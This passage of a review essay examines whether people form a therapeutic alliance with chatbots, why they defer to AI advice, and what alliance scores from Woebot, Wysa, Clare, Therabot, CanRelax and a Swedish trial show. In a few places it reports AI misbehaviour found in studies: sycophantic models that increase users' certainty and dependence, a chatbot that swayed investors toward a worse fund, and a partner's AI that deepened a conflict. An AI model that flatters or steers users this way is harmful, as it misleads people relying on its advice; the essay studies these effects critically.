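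The two groups of answers count somewhat against the idea that alliance scores with chatbots only measure satisfaction, since a general liking would probably have produced one group. Finding two rather than Bordin's three is not very surprising, because human clients' answers about goals and tasks often group together too. But 56 people is a small sample for this kind of analysis, and the two chatbots were similar, with an informal style and no memory. "Assistance" is also a weaker notion than agreement, since a satnav gives goal-oriented assistance without agreeing to the trip.

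### Whether users are attached

Psychologists have had a similar argument about the word "attachment". In the strict sense, which comes from research on children and their carers, an attachment figure is someone a person turns to for comfort (a "safe haven") and whose support makes it easier to explore (a "secure base"). People try to stay close to such a figure and suffer when separated from them. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) describes researchers who would require bonds with AI to meet this definition, and reports that some AI applications do evoke similar behaviour.

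A 2026 review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found that bonds with AI fall short of attachment in the strict sense. Guler, Coskun and colleagues also question the term in *Rethinking human-AI "attachment" in family systems* (2026). But Julian De Freitas, whose work the Harvard Business School AI Institute presents in *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, thinks attachment theory fits companion chatbots well. Companions are built for closeness, so he could be right about them even if the theory doesn't fit an assistant that someone mostly uses for emails.

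This dispute matters less to the question of authority than one might expect, because people follow the advice of accountants and family doctors without missing them between appointments. Even if Dana's bond with her assistant is not attachment, many other things could explain its influence on her.

### Replies to the critics

Defenders of the digital alliance can point out that research on human therapy also relies on one side's account. Clients' ratings predict outcomes about as well as therapists' do, so a client's sense of the alliance is informative even when the therapist sees it differently. Kaveladze and Schueller, quoted by Grodniewicz and Hohol, define the digital alliance as "a user-perceived alliance". *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* (2023) accepts an alliance of that kind but denies that chatbots can form a genuine therapeutic relationship.

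This reply justifies asking users what they feel, but it doesn't show that their feelings are enough to establish an alliance. A client's rating may predict improvement because it reflects something the therapist does, such as taking an objection to the diary seriously. Baldwin and colleagues' finding that the therapist's contribution mattered most is some evidence for this. A user's rating of a chatbot might instead reflect its fluent sympathy and not predict improvement.

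Improvement would not prove that there was an alliance either. *AI-Guided Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression and Anxiety* (2026) raises the possibility that users get better through structure, repetition and easy access. Writing exercises relieve distress in some groups, even though they involve no partner.

Researchers could learn more by using the observer version of the Working Alliance Inventory. Raters could read transcripts and judge whether a chatbot ever questioned a goal or changed a task after the user objected. That would test the complaint about mirroring, but not the one about care.

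A second reply is that even a one-sided bond can change what people believe and do. Psychologists call such bonds parasocial, as when viewers feel they know a television presenter who has never heard of them. Hung (2026), in a systematic review of parasocial relationships with AI, lists commercial persuasion and influence over consumers among the risks. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) compared human–chatbot interactions with the definition of a close relationship and found that they have some of its features, including mutual influence.

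*A bridge, not a destination* (2026) suggests that users may be projecting human qualities onto the system. Projection would explain the feeling of an alliance, but that feeling can still lead someone to act.

### Two separate questions

Researchers can study whether Dana acts as if she has an alliance with her assistant without deciding whether she has one. Whether the alliance exists depends on what the program is and what we require of a partner, so even a perfect WAI-SR score from every user would not settle the question.

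People can act as if they had an alliance with a chatbot without believing that they do. In a column for DIZH's *DSI Insights* (2025), a Zurich publication on digital society, Sedlakova suggests that we think of conversational AI as a fictional character instead of a digital therapist. The comparison is meant to keep users aware that they are dealing with a simulation. But people cry over characters they know are invented, and some have changed their lives after reading a novel, so Dana could think of her assistant as a fictional character and still resign on its advice.

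Whether a chatbot can be party to an alliance still matters for whether a user would be wise to take its word. Clients have reason to trust a therapist's word partly because the therapist has undertaken to look after their interests. If the critics are right that a chatbot has undertaken nothing, the user would need some other reason to trust it, such as a record of good advice.

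## The view that people defer to chatbots because they seem competent

Dana may have asked her assistant about resigning simply because its help with the email to her manager had worked. On this explanation, people follow a chatbot for much the same reasons they follow a good accountant. It answers quickly, fluently and confidently, it is often right, and it seems to have nothing to gain from its answers. Users may also grow fond of it, but only as a by-product of the help. Strong counted expertness as one of three sources of a counsellor's influence, and the competence view attributes most of a chatbot's influence to it.

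People act on a chatbot's advice even after talking to it only briefly. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), people in the UK discussed their health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and 75% later reported following its advice. That is not long to form a bond, although Telari's participants felt closer to a warm chatbot after only eight minutes.

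### Preference for algorithmic advice

Psychologists long assumed that people distrust a machine's judgement. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite in several tasks. In one, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their guess. The advice was always 163 pounds, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

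weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people. At those rates, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was then advised 163 would move to 152 if the advice came from the algorithm and to 149 if it came from other people.

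The same preference appeared when people predicted how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict that result, and on average the researchers expected people to favour human advice. The algorithm had no name and held no conversation, so people can give a machine's advice extra weight without having a bond with it.

But the human advisers in these experiments were strangers from an earlier study, while Dana is choosing between the assistant, her sister and her own inclination. People's preference for algorithms weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did.

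Wider reviews are less favourable to AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled results from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which depended heavily on context and was changing fast. In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin and colleagues tried to explain why some studies find aversion and others find a preference for AI. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, they analysed more than 160 studies and found that people preferred AI only when it seemed more capable than humans and the task needed no personal touch. For instance, people liked AI sales forecasts but were reluctant to let AI diagnose skin cancer, even where it matched or beat human performance.

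By that rule, people should be especially wary of a machine's advice on a marriage or a job, but perhaps they are less wary of an assistant that seems to know them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tailored to you* with 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a questionnaire for another, and no personalisation for a third.

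Personalisation did not make people more willing to take advice. After the first session it made them less willing, possibly because of the chatbot's instructions, since the version with memory had nothing to remember yet. As the days passed, people in all three groups saw the chatbot as more competent, felt closer to it and reported taking more of its advice. By the end they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. This is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to AI in personal matters, although the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to an AI every day. Because perceived competence and closeness rose together, the study can't show which of them made the advice more acceptable.

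### Intelligence and feeling

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) came closer to separating the two. They asked 410 Americans which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them an answer labelled as ChatGPT's, and let them change their own. Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of ten kinds of thinking, such as planning and reasoning, and of ten feelings, such as happiness and guilt.

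People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more feeling took it slightly less often. Participants who thought it might be conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they did not follow its advice more often. These results favour the competence view, and they are also a reason not to treat stated trust as a measure of deference. However, the questions were factual, such as the population of Colombia, and a chatbot's capacity for emotion probably matters little to most people seeking that kind of answer. Colombatto and colleagues accept that it might matter more for advice on relationships or mental health.

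### ChatGPT against couple therapists

In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT with professionals on such personal matters. They wrote 18 short scenes from couple therapy and recruited 13 experts, mostly psychologists, who knew they were competing with ChatGPT. Each expert answered nine scenes, and their colleagues chose the best answers. The researchers told GPT-4 to show empathy and build an alliance, then chose the best of its answers too.

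For each scene, 830 people in the United States read either the therapist's reply or ChatGPT's, without knowing which it was. They recognised the therapists' replies as human 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's as artificial 51.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They also rated each reply on five statements, such as whether it understood the speaker and whether a good therapist would say it. Out of a possible total of 5 to 35, ChatGPT averaged 27.72 and the therapists 26.12.

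The raters' guesses about authorship made a larger difference. Replies scored 29.46 when raters thought a therapist had written them and 23.78 when they thought ChatGPT had.

| Actual author | Rater guessed a therapist | Rater guessed ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29.97 | 25.50 |
| Therapist | 28.80 | 22.74 |

Hatch and colleagues noticed after collecting their data that raters gave lower ratings to replies they thought a machine had written. Unlike Logg and colleagues, who assigned their labels, they did not assign these beliefs, so the pattern does not establish that the belief lowered the rating. A rater who found a reply clumsy may have decided for that reason that it came from ChatGPT.

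Either way, ChatGPT's replies seemed at least as skilled as the professionals', and a machine's reputation for accuracy didn't contribute to that impression. Thoroughness may explain some of it, since ChatGPT's replies were nearly twice as long. When the team used software to classify the replies, ChatGPT's advantage in empathy and connection was no longer reliable once they controlled for length and the kinds of words used. The raters' five answers were also correlated and formed one general score, much as clients' ratings of a counsellor's expertness and likeability often do, so the study can't separate seeming competent from seeming kind. It also didn't require anyone to take the advice.

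Readers have some reason to take fluency as a sign of skill, because a person who can write three clear paragraphs about a marriage has usually thought about marriages. *The Embodied Hijack*, a review of how people respond to AI, cites evidence that users treat a language model's fluent output as a sign of understanding even when its performance on unfamiliar tasks suggests otherwise. A model writes just as smoothly when it lacks the relevant facts, so its fluency is much weaker evidence of skill than a person's.

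### Wanting an answer

The therapist declined when the client with the thought diary asked to be told what to do, but a chatbot will usually give such advice. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) gave the same scripted messages from two fictional clients to 17 therapists and to chatbots available in May 2024. On average, the chatbots made 7.4 suggestions and asked for more detail 3.4 times, while the therapists made 3.0 suggestions and asked for more detail 6.6 times. Scholich and colleagues consider it a serious fault to give so much advice after asking so little.

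*LLM-based chatbots for academic stress counseling* (2026) compared two chatbot styles with 44 students. The "Didactic" chatbot was directive and focused on solutions, while the "Socratic" one relied on questions meant to help students reach their own conclusions. The Didactic chatbot reduced stress more and received higher alliance scores. Students found the Socratic one less helpful, and it left them with less clarity, insight and comfort. In human counselling, by contrast, Socratic dialogue often goes with a deeper relationship.

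One explanation is that people expect software to supply answers, as a search engine does. Another is that they assume, like Weizenbaum's imagined patient, that a therapist has a reason for asking a question, but do not assume this of a program. The subject probably mattered too, because standard advice on planning and rest helps a lot with exam stress but much less with grief.

The stress study's alliance scores fit the idea that people come to like a chatbot because it is useful. Students rated the relationship higher when the chatbot told them what to do, just as Xu's students had bonded more readily with Woebot, which gave advice. But the stress study did not measure whether students followed the advice, and people can want a chatbot's advice without deferring to it, as when they ask for a straight opinion in order to argue with it.

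### Seeming to have no stake

A friend who advises Dana to stay may want to keep her as a colleague, whereas the assistant appears to have no such motive. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), a study of couples who used a chatbot together, participants often described the chatbot as neutral, and one contrasted its impartiality with the biases of human go-betweens. Several couples asked it directly for relationship advice.

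People may see machines as objective partly because they think of them as performing calculations. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define an algorithm, the most common kind of answer (42%) was a calculation or equation. Unlike a calculation, an assistant trained partly on users' approval can be biased towards the user, and its owner may have commercial interests in the answer.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested whether an obvious interest weakens a chatbot's influence. Participants chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. One fund paid more for any amount invested, though this was hard to see. A chatbot promoted one of the two funds, chosen at random. Compared with no advice, the chatbot raised the share of people who chose the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted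 that fund, and lowered that share by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one.

Telling participants that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a financial interest in their choice had no detectable effect on how much it swayed them. Its influence can't have depended on seeming neutral, at least over investments. Human advisers on commission also swayed people, but less. The transcripts suggest that the chatbot was better at arguing, although it used much the same arguments as the humans.

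Investors who agreed because the chatbot's reasons convinced them were not deferring to it. But participants could have found the better fund by converting both fees to percentages of the amount invested and adding them, so those who accepted an argument for the worse fund took at least part of it on trust.

### When deference is warranted

Following a source without checking it is often sensible. The advice in Logg's weight experiment was off by one pound, so people who relied on it more made better guesses, and discounting algorithmic advice made the security professionals less accurate. Deferring to a source is justified when it is reliable on that kind of question, has the facts the answer depends on, and has given the user some reason to believe both.

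A source's reputation can lead people to trust it more than its accuracy warrants. The "ChatGPT" answers in the population quiz came from earlier participants and were right 62% of the time, no more often than people's own first answers. Participants switched to them in 58% of disagreements and gained no accuracy. Switching was understandable, since they could expect a real chatbot to know more about populations than they did. But those who happened to receive better advice did not follow it more often, so the quality of the advice had little to do with their trust.

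Even a well-informed source may lack the facts of the case. In an Oxford Internet Institute study of people using language models for medical decisions, users often didn't know what information to provide and struggled to tell good answers from bad. Newer models' questions may be better, but their advice still depends on what the user can report.

Dana's question about resigning contains several smaller ones. The assistant probably knows how much notice employees must usually give, and can work out how long her savings would last if she supplies the figures. Whether her manager is hostile or merely overworked is harder for it to judge, because it has only her account. Whether a steady salary is worth another year of dread depends on what she values. An assistant might notice from months of conversation that she is happier when she talks about teaching new drivers, and point this out. That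 would be useful evidence, but it would not make the assistant an authority on what she wants.

People often ask chatbots about other people's motives. *ASIDE* (2026) surveyed 90 young adults in relationships, many of whom had used AI after a conflict to infer the other person's thoughts or motives. A chatbot can list common reasons for going silent after a quarrel but has little basis for saying which applies to a particular partner. One woman interviewed for the study said that her partner's AI "kept exaggerating and deepening the conflict" after hearing only his side. The other partner may not see the chatbot as neutral. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) cites a man who felt "ambushed with the thoughts and opinions of a robot" during arguments with his girlfriend.

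Sycophancy makes this worse, because agreement can look like competence. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a live-chat experiment in which a sycophantic model made users more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted its performance more. "By default, AI advice does not tell people that they're wrong," the study's lead researcher, Myra Cheng, said in HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026).

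Users notice some bad advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons. Noticing poor reasons protects Dana from badly argued advice, but less from well-argued advice based on her own incomplete account.

### Where the two views part

Suppose two versions of the assistant advise Dana to stay in her job and give the same reasons, but one is warm and the other is plain. If Dana defers to the assistant because it seems competent, she should be about equally likely to take either version's advice. Learning that it had misjudged several similar cases should also make her much more doubtful of its advice. If she defers because of her bond with it, the warm version should sway her more.

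A fair test would also have to measure how competent people thought each version was, since a warmer chatbot could gain influence because people mistake its warmth for skill.

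## What alliance scores with chatbots show, and whether they predict improvement

Average WAI-SR scores for chatbots range from about 3.4 to 4.1 out of 5, close to what clients give human therapists. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though developers have taken it as evidence that people bond with a program much as they do with a professional. Little evidence shows that people who rate a chatbot highly later improve more, and the evidence that exists is more about tasks and goals than the bond.

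### Scores for five chatbots

People with a stake in the product took part in all of the best-known studies. Darcy, Daniels and colleagues all worked for Woebot Health when they assessed its chatbot, Woebot, in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (2021). Wysa's maker contributed to *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022), as did academics in the United States and India.

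Clare is a voice and text chatbot that the Berlin company clare&me built on a large language model. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2025) surveyed its users in *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, which lists both Berlin's Charité hospital and clare&me among the authors' affiliations. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) describe a trial of the chatbot Therabot in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. Michael Heinz and Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth's medical school led this trial of their own software.

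The fifth chatbot, Pat, coaches parents between sessions of a group course on managing children's behaviour. Mostovoy, Pineda and colleagues' *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* (2026) lists Pat's maker, ParenteAI, and several universities as affiliations.

None of the five studies had a comparison group that rated a human therapist. The last column shows where the human scores came from instead.

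| Chatbot | Who rated it | When | Mean score | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | 36,070 app users | 3–5 days after registering | 3.36 (bond 3.8) | Earlier studies of individual CBT (bond 4.0) and group CBT (bond 3.8) |
| Wysa | 1,205 app users with signs of anxiety or depression | Within 5 days of installing | 3.64 (bond 3.98) | Earlier studies of individual, group and internet CBT |
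| Clare | 348 of 527 people recruited through online advertisements | After 3–5 days | 3.76 (bond 3.82) | Earlier studies of outpatient therapy and group CBT |
| Therabot | Users in a trial of 210 adults | Within 4 weeks | 3.59 | Earlier studies of outpatient therapy |
| Pat | 54, 43 and 20 parents | Weeks 4, 8 and 12 | 4.10, 4.10 and 4.04 | An earlier study of psychotherapy (about 3.8) |

Therabot has been tested in the best trial. Heinz and colleagues recruited adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly gave 106 of them access to Therabot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Users sent an average of 260 messages each and spent about six hours with the chatbot. Im and Woo (2025) report in *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*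 that symptoms fell by 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants could trust and communicate with Therabot to a degree comparable to working with a mental health professional. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) repeats a similar comparison with outpatient therapy. But the trial compared Therabot with waiting, so it can show that Therabot helped more than waiting did, but not how the same people would have rated a therapist. Users' ratings of Therabot also varied widely, with a mean of 3.59 and a standard deviation of 1.27, compared with a standard deviation of 0.72 for Clare. Given that mean and spread, some users must have rated their relationship with Therabot below 2.5.

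Pat's scores are the highest, but the 88 parents, in Argentina and Paraguay, also attended live video sessions with a therapist, who assigned Pat's modules as homework and discussed them at the next meeting. Some of the parents' goodwill towards the therapist and the group probably carried over to Pat, as Mostovoy and colleagues acknowledge. They also suggest that a human and an AI together may produce a stronger alliance than either alone, but no group in the study had only one of the two. The steady averages at weeks 4, 8 and 12 are also weak evidence that individual parents' ratings held steady, because 59 parents gave a single rating and nobody gave three, so the averages mostly describe different people.

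### Why the comparison with human therapy is weak

People who sign up for a therapy chatbot are not a random sample of people who need therapy. More than a third of Clare's users said they wanted to avoid the embarrassment of discussing their problems with a human, and about as many said they wanted advice that was not influenced by their appearance. People with those reasons may rate a chatbot higher and a therapist lower than other people would. Researchers could address this by randomly assigning people to a chatbot or a therapist, but none of the five studies did.

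The human scores come from patients with quite different problems. The studies of Woebot and Clare treat a bond score of 3.45 or more as high, a threshold taken from a trial of therapy for chronic tinnitus.

The ratings also come very early. Clare's users could qualify for the survey after a single introductory call of three to six minutes, which leaves little time to agree on goals or try out a task. Only 8 of the 527 people who signed up were using another digital mental health tool, so few had anything to compare Clare with. A rating at that stage probably reflects a good first impression and some hope. In human therapy, too, part of the alliance seems to be what clients expect before they begin.

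Clare's more distressed users gave it higher alliance scores. The scores correlated at 0.37 with anxiety and depression, 0.34 with stress and 0.25 with loneliness. These users may have needed a listener more, or had fewer other people to talk to. Whatever the reason, a service that attracts lonelier users could earn a higher alliance score without doing anything better.

Woebot's claim to "human-level bonds" rests on only one part of the questionnaire, the bond score, which matched that of group CBT. MobiHealthNews' *Mental health chatbot does best when acknowledging it's not human* gives average scores of 3.25 for goals and 2.99 for tasks. Users liked Woebot more than they believed in the work it gave them, and in online therapy, agreement on tasks best predicts improvement. Users also answered the questionnaire inside their conversation with Woebot, which is a little like rating a therapist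 who is in the room. Finally, a questionnaire written for two people may not measure the same thing when one of them is a program.

Finally, many users never gave a rating. The 36,070 people in the Woebot study came from two pools of 100,009 and 77,203 registrations, so the average leaves out most people who signed up. In the Wysa study, only 226 of the 1,205 users completed the questionnaire again three days later. The average rose from 3.64 to 3.75, a difference that chance could explain.

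### Who stayed with Clare

A high early alliance score does not guarantee that people will keep using a chatbot. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, the follow-up to the Clare survey, Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026) tracked the 348 active users for eight weeks. Only 53 of them (15%) were still using Clare and completed the survey at four weeks, and only 21 (6%) did so at eight.

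People who remained had given Clare lower early alliance scores than those who left, the opposite of what one would expect. The 53 who remained at four weeks had given an average early score of 3.20, against 3.76 for all 348, so the other 295 must have averaged about 3.86. The 21 who remained at eight weeks had started lower still, at 2.91.

Distress may explain part of this, since more distressed users gave higher scores at first and were more likely to drop out. Some people may have got what they wanted within a few days. Participants received €15 for completing the survey, which may have kept some less enthusiastic users in the study. A high score in the first week did not predict that a user would come back.

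Among the 53, the average alliance score rose slightly, from 3.20 to 3.40, although the 95% confidence interval for the change just includes zero (−0.01 to 0.42). Over the same four weeks, their average use of Clare fell from ten messages and 1.8 calls in the first week to fewer than three messages and 0.4 calls in the fourth. Those who sent more messages tended to rate the alliance lower, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.36. Perhaps people wrote more when Clare had not understood them, but the study did not examine the reasons.

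At four weeks, the remaining users reported less stress and social anxiety and greater satisfaction with life, but slightly more loneliness. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of this was due to Clare. Alliance scores were barely related to depression, anxiety, loneliness or social anxiety at that point, with all correlations 0.20 or weaker.

### People who use ChatGPT for support

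Most chatbots with published alliance scores are not the ones people turn to for mental health support. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 psychology students and 276 members of the public in Belgium who had used a chatbot for this purpose. ChatGPT was by far the most common choice, used by 96% of the students and 87% of the public. Nobody mentioned Woebot or Wysa, perhaps because neither is available in Dutch.

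The survey used a translation of the Digital Working Alliance Inventory, whose totals run from 6 to 42. Students averaged 26.4 and the public 29.1. That is about 3.3 and 3.6 on a five-point scale, but the questions differ from those of the WAI-SR and partly measure willingness to be led. The scores show that people can feel moderately well supported and guided by an assistant not built for therapy. About half of the public sample said good support was one reason they used a chatbot.

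People with higher alliance scores used chatbots for support more often. The correlation was 0.36 among students (95% interval 0.15 to 0.54) and 0.26 among the public (0.13 to 0.38). The study of Clare found the opposite pattern, but it measured how much people wrote rather than how often they had such conversations. A stronger alliance might bring people back, or frequent use might build the alliance. People who find chatbots useful might also score higher and use them more often.

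The researchers recruited the public through LinkedIn, newspaper and magazine articles, and lectures, asking for people who already used chatbots in this way. Anyone who had tried it once and been put off was unlikely to reply. The survey also didn't measure symptoms over time. Four in five people in the public sample found the conversations helpful, but they could have felt that way without their mental health improving.

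### Whether the scores predict improvement

Most trials of therapy chatbots did not measure or report the alliance, so they can't show whether it predicts improvement. Of the 14 studies of CBT chatbots in Im and Woo's review, only two have an alliance result, the Therabot trial and a trial of the Chinese chatbot XiaoE with 148 university students. XiaoE reduced depression more than an e-book or a general chatbot did, and received higher alliance scores. This is what we would expect if the alliance helped, but the students may instead have improved more and rated XiaoE more highly because it taught them CBT techniques, which gave them something useful to do.

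The most direct evidence comes from CanRelax, an app that teaches relaxation and mindfulness to adults with cancer. Its designers worked hard to build a bond between users and its scripted chatbot, Lumy, which uses people's nicknames, celebrates their progress and adapts each weekly session to earlier ones. In *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*, Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026) asked 117 users to rate the alliance after four weeks and measured their distress after ten.

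The researchers calculated partial correlations, which show how closely two measures are related after accounting for other factors, in this case initial distress, age, sex and how much people had expected the app to help. A negative correlation means that people with higher alliance scores tended to be less distressed six weeks later.

| Part of the alliance | Mean score (1–5) | Partial correlation with later distress | 95% interval |
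|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | 4.04 | −0.10 | −0.27 to 0.09 |
| Goals | 3.46 | −0.19 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
| Tasks | 2.79 | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
| Total | 3.43 | −0.18 | −0.35 to 0.00 |

Of the three parts of the alliance score, users rated the bond highest and the tasks lowest, but the tasks had the strongest relation to how users felt later and the bond had the weakest. All three correlations are small, and their order is the same as in the earlier research on internet-based treatment. The total score accounts for about 3% of the variation in later distress that the other factors left unexplained.

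The bond may still matter. Its interval includes −0.20, so the true value could be as strong as the estimate for tasks. At least a quarter of users also gave Lumy the highest possible bond score, and the questionnaire can't distinguish between them, which makes any real relation harder to detect.

The wording of the questions may also have contributed. The bond questions were about Lumy, while those on goals and tasks were about the CanRelax app as a whole, including its recorded exercises. The scores may partly show that people liked Lumy more than the exercises, and that the exercises had more to do with whether they felt better. Only 117 of the 277 people in the dataset provided enough information for the analysis, and only 19 of them were men, so the study provides very little evidence about men.

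Expectations also complicate any link between alliance scores and improvement, because a hopeful user might both rate a chatbot highly and be more likely to improve. People who expected more from CanRelax before they started gave it higher alliance scores. Schläpfer and colleagues adjusted for expectations, but most chatbot studies do not.

### The Swedish trial of AI and human feedback

A Swedish trial tried to separate the effect of what a helper does from the effect of who people think the helper is. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) gave adults with social anxiety a nine-week online course, in which they learned about the condition and practised facing situations they feared. Most groups also received written feedback on their homework about once a week.

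Some participants received feedback from a therapist. Ten of the 13 therapists were psychology students in their final semester, and three were licensed psychologists. Other participants received feedback drafted by an OpenAI model, which was instructed to match a therapist's style and clinical content. A licensed psychologist read each draft before it was sent but never changed one.

The researchers then told about half of each group that a human had written their feedback and the other half that an AI had. All participants had agreed in advance that they might be misled about some aspects of the treatment. Another 44 people took the course without feedback, and 43 went on a waiting list. After treatment, participants who had received feedback rated who they thought had written it, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human).

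| Who wrote the feedback | What participants were told | People assigned | Mean belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | Human | 45 | 58 |
| Therapist | AI | 43 | 30 |
| AI | Human | 44 | 35 |
| AI | AI | 44 | 22 |

The course reduced social anxiety. Participants started at about 40 on a scale from 0 to 68, and those who took the course finished almost 14 points lower than those on the waiting list. Neither the true source of the feedback nor the stated source made a detectable difference.

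The trial did not show that AI feedback is as good. The researchers had planned to call it "non-inferior" if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.32 points. They estimated that people with AI feedback finished 1.15 points worse, but the 95% interval ran from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse, so they could not rule out a disadvantage that large. A second analysis gave about a 79% chance that the two sources were within 3.32 points of each other, a 17% chance that AI feedback was worse by more than that, and a 4% chance that it was better by more than that.

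The alliance results were similar. Participants rated the alliance every week on a six-item questionnaire based on the WAI-SR, and their ratings rose during treatment. Neither the true source (*p* = 0.17), the stated source (*p* = 0.56) nor a mismatch between the two (*p* = 0.76) had a detectable effect. On this evidence, people who believed the feedback was meant to be from an AI did not form a noticeably weaker alliance. Their ratings averaged 0.65 points lower, with an interval from 2.86 points lower to 1.57 points higher.

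This is surprising because, before the trial, 74% of those screened thought the treatment would be more credible with human feedback, and only 14% thought so of AI feedback. People may have stopped caring about the source once they had useful comments, or many may never have fully believed what the researchers told them about it. Those who received AI feedback under a human label rated its source at only 35 out of 100, so on average they suspected an AI. The trial therefore compared people with different degrees of suspicion more than people with firm and opposite beliefs.

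A more serious problem is that the group without feedback improved about as much as those who had it, although only 20 of its 44 members completed the final questionnaire. If weekly feedback added little to the course, it would hardly matter who wrote it. A treatment that depended more on conversation might give a different result.

Hlynsson and colleagues also asked whether the alliance predicted improvement. They divided the treatment into three phases and used the 86 people with complete ratings who had received feedback. In simplified form, their model was:

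next phase's anxiety = constant + 0.98 × this phase's anxiety − 0.11 × this phase's alliance + error

Among people with equal anxiety in one phase, those who rated the alliance one point higher had anxiety 0.11 points lower, on average, in the next phase (95% interval 0.01 to 0.22). Anxiety did not predict later alliance. This order of events fits the idea that the alliance contributes to improvement. The standardized effect is about 0.07, almost the same as the session-to-session effect Flückiger and colleagues found in human therapy.

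The resemblance is encouraging but may be a coincidence. Flückiger and colleagues compared each client's better and worse sessions, whereas the Swedish researchers compared different people. There, people who are generally optimistic might both give higher ratings and recover faster. The researchers tried a model that would have separated these explanations, but they had too little data. They also acknowledge that the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran. The analysis combined people who received feedback from an AI with people who received it from a human, so it can't show that the alliance predicts improvement when the helper is an AI.

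The trial's size limits all of these findings. The trial stopped early with 263 of a planned 480 participants, which left it only a 50–60% chance of establishing non-inferiority if AI feedback was as good. Only 96 of the 176 people who received feedback provided final anxiety scores. The researchers registered the trial in April 2026, when recruitment was ending, and Carlbring had received fees from OpenAI within the previous three years. Although the psychologist's review changed nothing, the results apply to supervised messages sent once a week, which are very different from Dana's unsupervised conversations with an assistant several evenings a week.

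### A trial that would settle the matter

Neither the true source nor the stated source changed the alliance in the Swedish trial, so the trial couldn't show how a change in the alliance affects symptoms. To test that, researchers would have to vary the bond and keep everything else the same.

Researchers could randomly assign people to two versions of one therapy chatbot. Both would set the same exercises in the same order and give the same reasons for them. One would also acknowledge feelings, recall personal details and respond warmly to progress, while the other would be polite and plain. Telari and colleagues' experiments suggest that a few lines of instruction to the chatbot would be enough to make people feel closer to the warmer version.

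The researchers would need to check that the warm version raised the bond score without also making the exercises seem more worthwhile or the chatbot more competent. If it did all three, they could say that warmth helped but not that the bond was the reason. They would also need to follow up people who stopped using either version, given what happened with Clare. If users of the warm version improved more, the bond would have helped them. If they gave higher scores but improved no more, the bond score would mainly measure how pleasant the chatbot was.

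The main obstacle is size. Suppose the warm version raised bond scores by half a standard deviation, and suppose the bond's correlation of −0.10 with distress in the CanRelax study was entirely cause and effect. Users of the warm version would then finish only 0.05 standard deviations less distressed (0.5 × 0.10). A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

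people per group ≈ 16 ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²

Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take 6,400 people in each group. If the correlation were −0.27, the strongest that the CanRelax interval allows, each group would still need almost 900. Few university teams could recruit and keep that many, but a company with a popular chatbot probably could, since Woebot Health collected ratings from 36,070 users in under a year.

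## Whether a bond makes people follow a chatbot's advice

If a bond gives a chatbot influence, people should follow its advice more readily when they feel closer to it. The evidence so far supports this only weakly. In a short experiment, a warmer assistant was no more persuasive. In a month-long trial, a friendlier chatbot made people feel clearly better understood but only slightly more reliant on it.

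### An assistant against the experts

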